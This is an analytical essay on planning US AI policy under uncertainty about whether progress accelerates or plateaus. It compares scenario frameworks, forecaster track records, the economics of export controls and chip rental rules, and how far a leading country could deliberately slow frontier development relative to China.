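Waiting makes less sense for chip factories, which take years to build. A careful follower would hold back on the most expensive training runs while building up its chip industry as fast as possible, which is close to what China is doing. This strategy works well in a plateau and fairly well if AI speeds up gradually, but it would fail if a takeoff came within the next year or two, before the new factories could produce enough chips.

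### How American talk of a race can change China's choice

Americans have talked about an AGI race for years. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A 2025 commentary in The Wire China objected that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI.

Some of the people who warned about China stood to profit from military spending on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Scale AI and Palantir, which had also pushed for more military spending on AI, both won lucrative Pentagon contracts.

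In the model above, such talk could make racing more attractive to China. Confident American predictions of superintelligence might persuade Chinese leaders that a takeoff is likely, which would raise q. Talk of military superiority suggests the United States would use its lead against them, which raises D. Even careful analysis can sound like a threat. After Stokes's report, a South China Morning Post headline said the United States had been urged to consider military strikes to stop China from getting AGI first. Stokes had to explain on X that analysing an attack was not the same as recommending one.

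Nobody has shown that American talk alone has changed Chinese policy, but there is much stronger evidence that American actions have. Kyle Chan traces the urgency of China's chip programme to the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and chip-making machines, and to the export controls of 2022 and 2023. For now, the controls limit China's access to chips, which reduces what it could gain by racing. But they also gave China a reason to build the chip industry it would need to race later, and Americans who already believe in a race can point to that industry as proof.

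## How can a government plan without knowing which future it is in?

A government can test each policy against several possible futures, then favour policies that work in most of them or that it can reverse. It still has to judge how likely each future is, and forecasters give it little help in estimating the odds of a plateau because they rarely ask about one directly. However, many decisions depend less on the odds than on what the government would gain or lose in each future.

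### Eight possible worlds

In 2025, Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the government had to plan for the "distinct possibility" of powerful AI arriving within a couple of years. He did not think it was certain even by 2030.

Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems in the US government, then developed a way to plan under this uncertainty. *Foreign Affairs* published their essay, "Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", in January 2026, and Kritik Bakış reprinted it. They ask three questions:

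- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or plateau for an extended period? In the second case, AI is "bounded and jagged": it has impressive uses, but its abilities are uneven and reach a limit, at least for a while.
- Will rivals be able to copy breakthroughs easily, or will catching up be slow and expensive?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or does it plan to copy American advances and sell them cheaply?

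Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight possible worlds. The table uses Sullivan and Feldman's numbering, and the two worlds in each row differ only in how AI progresses.

| Catching up | China | If AI accelerates towards superintelligence | If AI stays bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | World 1: consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as possible, protect laboratories and seek mutual restraint | World 5: fund research and manufacturing for the long term, adopt AI quickly and spread American systems abroad |
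| Hard | Not racing | World 2: protect the frontier, let safety set the pace and share access with allies | World 6: concentrate on safety and broad benefits, and share systems selectively |
| Easy | Racing | World 3: race defensively, strengthen cyber and biological defences, and cooperate against rogue states and terrorists | World 7: innovate at least as fast as China, finance American AI abroad and consider releasing safe versions openly |
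| Easy | Not racing | World 4: use a brief lead to build defences, and invest in robotics and exports | World 8: make American and allied systems the global default, and let expected revenue guide investment |

### What changes if only AI progress changes

When China is racing and catching up is hard, Sullivan and Feldman think the case for an emergency response depends on superintelligence. If AI stays bounded, they still want high research spending, but not a wartime mobilisation. In that case, they worry less about losing control of AI and more about people misusing it, for example in cyberattacks. They also see more urgency in getting American systems widely adopted before cheaper Chinese ones are.

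Whether AI progress plateaus matters much less for policy when catching up is hard and China is not racing. In both cases, the United States has time to make its systems safe and can choose whom to share them with. But Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

When copying is easy and China is racing, the best policy depends most on whether superintelligence is possible. If it is, the government has to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and rogue states. If AI stays bounded, secrecy achieves little, so Sullivan and Feldman suggest open-sourcing safe versions of important systems or licensing them widely. A government can't recall a model's weights once they are published, so publishing them because it wrongly expects a plateau could do permanent damage. If it withholds them because it wrongly expects superintelligence,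 it can still release them later.

If copying is easy and China is not racing, superintelligence would give the United States a short time alone at the frontier. It could use that time to strengthen its defences or to try to stop others from catching up. With bounded AI, the competition would be more like the one over 5G mobile networks, which depended on deployment and scale.

Some investments, including those in chips, electricity, basic research, skilled people and alliances, are useful in almost every world. The framework is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on each, because the right amount depends on which world the country is in. For example, a country needs electricity in all eight worlds, but building power stations at wartime speed is justified in only some of them.

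Sullivan and Feldman recommend that policymakers first choose the world they think most likely and check whether each proposal makes sense there. Policymakers should then ask what the proposal would do in the most dangerous worlds and whether they could reverse it. The government would keep a plan ready for each world, and intelligence agencies would watch the pace of AI progress, the speed of copying and Chinese investment for signs of change.

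### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) divides people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

Sprinters expect AGI soon and think the first country to build it will gain a lasting, perhaps permanent, advantage. They would build huge data centres as fast as possible, hoard advanced chips and try to hold back Chinese AGI development. To pay for this, they might delay or cancel a new fighter aircraft or attack submarine. If AGI did not arrive, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China strengthened its industry.

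Marathoners expect AI to change one industry after another, but they don't expect AGI by 2030 and think it may never arrive. They care most about using AI widely and cheaply, so they would build smaller data centres near users, expand the electricity grid and recruit talent from India and elsewhere. Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and fear a financial bubble. They would rather buy ships and long-range weapons. If they were wrong, the United States would have to accept Chinese dominance in AI or pay even more to catch up.

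Webster recommends the marathon "for now", because it would let the government expand or shrink its AI programme as evidence arrives. He also suggests that marathoners could prepare for a sprint, for example by laying the groundwork for a very large AGI data centre.

Webster's camps combine questions that Sullivan and Feldman separate. Someone who expects AGI next year but thinks China would copy it within months belongs in their World 3 or 4 but has no obvious place among Webster's camps. But Webster takes more seriously the possibility that AI will disappoint investors. Even Sullivan and Feldman's bounded worlds assume that AI has impressive economic and military uses.

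Webster thought in August 2025 that AGI was unlikely in the near term. METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic has made that judgement less secure. His case for flexibility is stronger, but only if the government can speed up in time, which is hard when something takes as long to build as a chip factory.

### What two answers to each question leave out

AI progress could slow down and then accelerate. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. One of his reasons for expecting later dates is that a compute shortage around 2028 might slow progress more than he expects.

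Suppose such a shortage causes a plateau from 2028 to 2032, and then a new method leads to a takeoff. A government might conclude in 2030 that it was in World 8, spend less on frontier research and rely on open models. That policy would be reasonable in 2030 but would leave the country badly prepared for 2033. Sullivan and Feldman allow for this in principle, since they tell governments to keep watching for change. But their table describes eight worlds without showing how one could turn into another, so a planner has to add dates.

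Steady progress doesn't fit the first question well either. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that AI advances continuously, with no single threshold that gives a country a decisive advantage. This is a good reason to distrust sharp categories but a weaker reason to dismiss a decisive lead, because a technology that improves gradually can still give its owner a large advantage if it improves fast enough.

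The other two questions have no clear answer at the end of 2026. China's seven-month lag suggests that catching up is neither easy nor very hard. Several Chinese companies are racing, although the central government probably isn't. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that each answer could be a matter of degree and suggest using probabilities.

Those probabilities depend on one another, and a planner who ignores this will underestimate the chance of the worst race and overestimate the chance of the most comfortable lead. Suppose a planner gives superintelligence a 40% chance, hard catch-up 50% and a racing China 50%. If the three are independent, World 1, the worst race, has a 10% chance (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). But China is more likely to race if superintelligence looks possible. If the chance of a race is 80% in that case and 30% otherwise, the overall chance of a race is still 50%, but the chance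 of World 1 rises to 16%. The chance of World 2, in which the United States reaches superintelligence without a Chinese rival and has its most comfortable lead, falls from 10% to 4%.

A plateau also makes catching up easier. In October 2026, Sullivan estimated the American lead at about six months and warned against sacrificing safety to keep it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In a plateau, the United States would keep the "comfortable lead" of World 6 for longer than six months only if something else held China back, most likely a shortage of chips.

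Both frameworks also define success from the American point of view. Webster values India partly as a source of researchers, and Sullivan and Feldman want other countries to run on American systems. An Indian or Indonesian planner might care more about whether a foreign government could cut off access to a model. A Chinese planner would change the third question to ask whether the United States would use superintelligence to coerce China. Sullivan and Feldman do say that their framework would need to change if other countries joined the race.

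Planners who started from different questions would also arrive at different worlds. RAND built another set of eight scenarios around whether AGI development is centralised or spread among many developers. Sullivan and Feldman consider that choice mainly as a policy within World 1, although it could decide who controls AGI in any country. Like Sullivan and Feldman, RAND judges outcomes by whether they favour the United States.

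### What odds do forecasters give?

Most published forecasts estimate when AI will reach a milestone, which is little help in judging whether a plateau will come first. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) gives later dates. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (chosen for a strong record of predicting world events) expects it in 2047.

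Part of the difference comes from the institute's definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Whatever the definition, a date of 2050 could mean 25 years of slow, steady progress, or it could mean rapid progress until 2028, followed by a 15-year plateau and then a new method. Those futures call for very different policies in 2030.

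The institute has also asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the pace of AI progress (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Panelists estimated what percentage of their fellow panelists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert expected 28% to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

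The 28% is the share of panelists expected to choose "slow", not the probability of a plateau. An expert who is certain that 28 out of 100 panelists will choose "slow" gives the same answer as one who sees a 28% chance that all of them will. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the institute reported these shares as probabilities, and that even its slowest scenario is "extremely aggressive". Panelists had to choose the closest match, so "slow" would cover both a complete halt and progress that many people would call fast.

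Forecasters can also give similar numbers for opposite reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters often predicted similar levels of progress, but some panelists attributed the rapid construction of data centres to a bubble. Planners need to know about that disagreement because a burst bubble could cause a plateau.

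The AI Futures Project's forecasts address acceleration more directly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that by the end of 2027, an AI company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

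Lifland and colleagues changed their minds quickly. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report on Anthropic. They were right to respond to such a surprise, but forecasts that move this far on evidence from one company could move back. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it fails when AI takes longer.

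The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 considers a plateau, but it calls slower, steady and faster progress all plausible without giving odds. In October 2025, its leaders thought capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to plateau (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). They reasoned that recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs, which suggested that developers would find other ways to improve models without bigger runs.

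Surveys could ask better questions. For example, a small pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI progress would be to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. To measure the chance of a plateau, a survey could ask whether the best ECI score will rise by less than 5 points, about a third of the recent pace, in any 12 months before 2030.

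### How far to trust the forecasters

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

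The mathematics forecasts were much less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof.

This record is a reason to take early dates seriously, but it doesn't make a plateau unlikely. Todd says that many of his own forecasts were too slow because he expected progress to fall partway back to its pace before 2024. He now gives more weight to the recent trend, which works well while the trend lasts but would miss the start of a plateau.

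Forecasts about China deserve even less trust. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's well-known AI predictions, and finds that the technical predictions held up but most of the political and geopolitical ones did not. A planner should therefore use especially wide ranges when estimating how likely China is to race.

### When does putting the frontier first pay?

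A simple calculation shows how much precision a government needs. Suppose that it can put the frontier first, spending more on the best models and less on spreading AI through the economy. Compared with a balanced policy, this gains 10 units if AI accelerates and loses 2 if it reaches a plateau. The numbers are invented. If p is the chance of acceleration, and the only alternative is a plateau, the policy pays when

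p · 10 > (1 − p) · 2

This is true when p is above 2/12, or about 17%. In general, the break-even probability is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If China can easily copy the results, the gain might fall to 3, and the break-even probability would rise to 40%.

| Loss in a plateau | Threshold if the gain is 10 | Threshold if the gain is 3 | Threshold if the gain is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
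| 0.5 | 5% | 14% | 33% |
| 2 | 17% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 33% | 63% | 83% |

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 2, a government that thinks acceleration has a 25% chance should make the same choice as one that thinks it has a 65% chance. If the gain is only 3, they should choose differently because the threshold lies between their estimates. If a government thinks easy and hard copying are equally likely, the average gain is 6.5 and the threshold is about 24%.

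The size of the loss is just as debatable. Chips and power stations built for training could still run models for customers during a plateau, which would reduce the loss. But if the government had neglected adoption while China concentrated on it, the loss could be much larger than 2.

Racing could also make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose that losing control of AI would do 100 units of harm, and that putting the frontier first raises the chance of this by 7 percentage points if AI accelerates. The added expected harm is 7 units, which cuts the gain from 10 to 3, as easy copying does. If the chance rises by 10 points, the gain disappears and the policy is never worthwhile.

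The calculation so far compares only two policies. A government could also prepare for acceleration without fully committing to it, for example by securing sites and electricity for large data centres. Suppose that this third policy gains only 6 if AI accelerates, because the government starts late, and loses 0.5 in a plateau.

| Chance of acceleration | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 8% | Balanced |
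| 8–27% | Prepare |
| Above 27% | Put the frontier first |

The original threshold of 17% was therefore misleading. At a 20% chance of acceleration, putting the frontier first has an expected gain of 0.4 over the balanced policy, but preparation has an expected gain of 0.8. This is a numerical example of Webster's argument for flexibility.

Such planning depends on having enough warning. If a takeoff were so fast that preparation gained only 2, preparing would never be the best choice. A government can improve its chances by doing the slowest work early. Sullivan proposed in 2025 that officials develop rules and standards in advance and decide when to use them as the technology changed. Writing those rules costs little compared with building a data centre, so even a small chance of acceleration justifies it.

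## Do export controls and a deliberate slowdown make sense in both futures?

Export controls are useful in both futures, but far more so if AI accelerates before China can make enough advanced chips of its own. In a long plateau, China would have time to replace the chips it cannot buy, though until then the shortage would limit how much AI it could run. A deliberate slowdown makes sense mainly if AI is accelerating. The United States would probably lose part of its lead, and how much depends on which work the laboratories slow down.

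### The rules at the start of December 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls and first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim, then at RAND, recalls that Nvidia designed new chips that met the limits and worked just as well, and that BIS took a year to close the loophole.

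The United States now bars exports of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. Since January 2026, BIS has considered, case by case, applications to sell China the older H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a 25% tariff, testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. BIS still normally denies permission to send the same chips to China from other countries, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

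In practice, Nvidia no longer ships H200s to China. It sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped without saying why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in.

Under the newest rule, in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the limit. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

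BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal power to control chip rentals. BIS used to say that its rules did not cover rentals, and it supported a bill that would give it this power. Congress has not passed the bill.

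### How forecasts shaped the controls

The official reason for the early controls was military. When BIS tightened them in October 2023, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said they kept a "clear focus on military applications". According to Transformer, some senior Biden officials had another motive, having come to believe after ChatGPT appeared that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says that new limits in December 2024, including some on high-bandwidth memory, were explicitly meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry.

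The Trump administration's policy first moved the other way, partly because several of its advisers expected a different future. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is not near, the US has less reason to keep chips from China and more reason to sell them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wanted the world to run on American technology and preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips too.

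The November rule does not show that officials have changed their forecast again, because it came days after a scandal over alleged Chinese espionage around Nvidia. Beijing denies the allegations.

### Fewer chips, then Chinese chips

Export controls take effect slowly because they limit new chips but don't remove existing ones. Heim argued in January 2025 that a Chinese lab could still gather the roughly 20,000 chips then needed to train a competitive model. He expected the controls to matter more once training required far more.

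A shortage of chips for running models can slow the models' improvement as well as limit how many customers a laboratory can serve. Somala argued in *Ban the H20* (March 2025) that reasoning models produce training data for their successors and that AI agents can do some of the research. A country with few chips for running models therefore gets less training data and less AI research. This matters most in an acceleration, when AI agents would do much of the research.

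The rule on rentals could affect China sooner because it threatens chips that Chinese labs already use. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented foreign chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. At the institute's rate of 3.25 months of delay for each halving of Chinese compute, losing all the rented chips would add a little over one month, and losing the smuggled chips as well would add nearly three months in total.

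Individual companies differ widely from those averages. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Moonshot relies heavily on foreign data centres, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to all of them. Zhipu's next flagship model is also late, but one source partly blames American defences against distillation, so chip controls alone may not explain the delay.

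Smaller labs cannot easily wait, because they make no profit and need new models to attract investors. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies that only apply AI have felt little effect so far. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of one such company explains that few of them train their own models.

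China's long-term answer is to use its own chips, but they are not ready to replace Nvidia's. The same Hindustan Times article reports that China's CXMT has begun making HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the American lead to grow in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

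### When controls pay

The value of export controls depends on whether the decisive years come before or after that move. Suppose controls cut China's compute to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but also push China to build up its own chip industry, so that its compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of doubling. These numbers are invented to show the pattern. The last column uses the institute's 3.25 months per doubling and ignores distillation.

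| Years after controls begin | China's compute, compared with no controls | Change in the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | +6.5 months |
| 3 | 49% | +3.4 months |
| 6 | 95% | +0.2 months |
| 9 | 186% | −2.9 months |

If a takeoff came in the first year or two, the United States would enter it with most of the benefit of export controls. If nothing decisive happened for nine years, the controls would have left China with more compute than it would have had without them.

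In a plateau, the last column matters less because China would eventually match the best American models anyway. The middle column still matters because, after three years, China could run only about half as much AI as it could without controls. That would affect its factories, armed forces and exports of AI services. But a chip too slow for a huge training run may be good enough to run a finished model, so Chinese chips could fill this gap earlier.

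The second assumption is open to doubt. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that American officials hoped H200 sales would slow China's drive for independence. Beijing then kept most of the chips out to protect demand for Chinese ones. China now seems determined to build its own industry whether or not Washington sells it chips. The earlier controls probably helped create that determination, but relaxing them would now do little to weaken it. If so, critics are right about the controls' past effects, but keeping them would do less harm than the table suggests.

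### What the controls cost

Controls also cost American companies sales. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) puts the damage to the global chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and warns that it will reduce research spending. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a bank's forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

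Both could be right in different futures. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell the chips China can't have to someone else, at little cost to itself. If a plateau ended the boom, Nvidia would no longer have other buyers waiting, and losing sales to China would hurt.

The risk of conflict would be highest if AI progress accelerates, which is also when export controls are most useful. The Cairo Review argues that if Beijing believed American companies were close to building AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider. The Review also blames the controls for blocking cooperation on AI safety.

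### Can the United States enforce them?

Enforcement has often been too slow for a race measured in months. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, an American chip equipment maker, paid a $252 million penalty in February 2026 for illegal exports to China in 2021 and 2022. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. Such a penalty may deter other companies, but it cannot restore a seven-month lead four years after the exports.

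Smuggling is harder to measure. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. This method works only after a model is finished. Nvidia's new location tracking for its chips could reveal smuggling earlier, if it proves hard to disable.

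The rental rule has gaps too. National Law Review points out that it does not cover data centres inside the United States. Abroad, Chinese customers can still use up to 757 H100s at each site, as long as none of them takes more than half of the site's computing power. To rent 20,000 chips, they would need at least 27 sites. BIS counts linked sites as one, so Chinese customers could not legally combine the sites for a single training run without a licence, but they could use them to run AI models for their own users. The rule therefore restricts training models more than using them, which suits a government that expects acceleration better than one that expects a plateau.

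### How far can the leader slow down?

Pacing means slowing frontier AI development on purpose, usually to gain time for safety work. In the September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei argues that democracies' lead limits how far they can slow. If they slow by more than that lead, he writes, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead" (quoted by Qian). He therefore wants stricter chip controls and action against distillation to make the lead as large as possible.

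His limit is on how much progress is given up, not how long the slowdown lasts. If China keeps its usual pace, American laboratories with a seven-month lead could stop completely for seven months, work at half speed for 14, or work at three-quarters speed for 28 before China caught up.

ChinaTalk questioned that assumption in December 2026, asking what would happen to Chinese AI if American AI slowed, given how much China gains by following closely. It concluded that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, and that the United States could regulate its labs without first reaching an agreement with China.

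### Limits on compute and automated research

In one scenario, laboratories face limits on what they can use, such as compute or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Capabilities rise slowly with compute, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind less than one might expect.

The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, which distillation cuts in half. This allows a rough test, but the estimate does not show how much distillation would reduce a smaller lead. The table compares the results if distillation always halves the lead with the results if it always cuts the lead by 6.5 months.

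| Compute that US laboratories give up | Advantage left | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16× | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8× | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three-quarters | 4× | 3.3 months | 0 |

Half seems more plausible because a follower has less to copy as it nears the leader. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore holds for moderate cuts, but a cut of three-quarters would be risky.

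These cuts are one-time losses, after which American compute starts growing again. A fixed cap would reduce the American advantage much more. If American compute stopped growing while China's grew 2.5-fold a year, the 16-fold advantage would disappear in about three years. Export controls would make it last longer by slowing China's growth, which is a good reason to combine the two policies.

A ban on automated research could do even more harm if AI progress accelerated. If AI doubled the pace of research and only the United States banned its use, China would gain ground every month once its laboratories had models good enough to do the research and chips to run them on. A short ban might therefore be safe, but a long one would not be unless China accepted it too.

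### Delaying releases

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, labs keep developing AI at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. This is not strictly pacing, because only the releases slow down. ChinaTalk expects the true US-China gap to last and perhaps widen, since Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from.

If American labs waited six months longer to release their models, the effect on the gap with China would depend on how much Chinese progress relies on new American releases. The table starts from a gap of seven months between public models, or nine months counting unreleased ones.

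| How far the delay sets China back | Gap between public models | Gap including unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |

The US lead over China does not shrink in any row when unreleased models are counted. But if China lost nothing, it would appear to the public to be almost level with the United States, and politicians might abandon the policy just as it was working. American labs would also lose revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

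The argument has three weak points. First, the value of copying is uncertain, as the estimates of fast-following show. Second, if Anthropic's and OpenAI's new defences work, Chinese laboratories already copy less, so a delay would hurt them less than ChinaTalk assumes. Third, American laboratories would have to protect their best weights from theft for six months longer.

A plateau would remove most of the benefit of withholding new American models, because withholding a model hardly better than the last would hide little from China. Customers would still wait longer for the new model, and so would developers who could use it to fix security flaws.

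### How large a lead would be enough?

According to Qian, Washington seems to assume, without saying so, that a larger lead over China is always better. Qian thinks the reason is partly psychological. China keeps trailing on benchmarks, but people point to its other supposed strengths and conclude that the US lead is still too small. They can then always argue against slowing down by saying that the US must get ahead first.

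A government that plans a particular slowdown can give a better answer:

lead needed = T · (c − s) + m

T is the length of the slowdown in months, c and s are China's and America's pace during it as fractions of their usual pace, and m is the lead in months that the United States wants at the end. Suppose the United States stops for six months and wants to keep a three-month lead. If China continues at full speed, the United States needs to start with a nine-month lead, which is more than the gap between the two countries' public models. If China slows to half speed because it has less to copy, a six-month lead is enough.

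Amodei and ChinaTalk differ mostly about c. Nobody has measured it, because American laboratories have not slowed for long enough for anyone to see how Chinese ones respond. A short, limited slowdown would provide useful evidence before a longer one. The length of the slowdown also has to be clear in advance, since no lead is large enough to survive an indefinite one.

### A slowdown is not a plateau

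In a technical plateau, China could catch up with the United States but not overtake it using the same method, and no government could order progress to resume. In a deliberate slowdown, the United States could resume whenever it liked, but China would not have to stop and could overtake it. Resuming would not automatically restore the US lead.

If companies keep installing chips and researchers keep finding better methods during a slowdown, the first models trained after it could be much stronger than the last ones trained before it. A government that wanted gradual progress would have to lift its limits in stages.

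A deliberate slowdown would also make a plateau harder to detect. If American progress slowed while labs were holding back, outsiders could not easily tell whether the method still had room to improve. A government could learn more by letting evaluators examine unreleased models and continue small scaling experiments.

If AI progress had already plateaued, a deliberate slowdown would sacrifice less progress than it would during an acceleration, because there would be little left to slow. It would also gain less time for safety work, because the plateau would already provide that time.

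### Talks with Beijing

An agreement with China would change the calculation more than a larger lead would. If both countries slowed equally, c and s would be the same, and the United States would need only the margin it wanted to keep.

The two governments have not gone that far. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks were due to continue at that month's summit in Shenzhen. None of these measures limits the pace of development, but an alert channel would be useful in both futures, since today's AI can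 already cause serious cyber incidents.

Export controls make a broader agreement harder. BIS issued the rental rule three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, and China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

Chinese state media treat American talk of a slowdown as part of the same policy. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's reprint of a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who say both sides of the American debate want to contain China. They say officials who reject a moratorium want to preserve American dominance, and companies that call for a slowdown want to stop competitors from catching up. One expert, Ma Jihua, predicts that no company will really slow down because each wants only the others to.

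The Global Times has an obvious interest in this interpretation and gives little attention to the safety concerns behind Amodei's proposal. But its claim is partly accurate, because Amodei openly wants to slow Chinese AI and extend the American lead. Chinese officials who believe a slowdown is meant to keep their country behind have little reason to join one. The controls that would make it safer for the United States to slow down alone may therefore make China less likely to slow down too.
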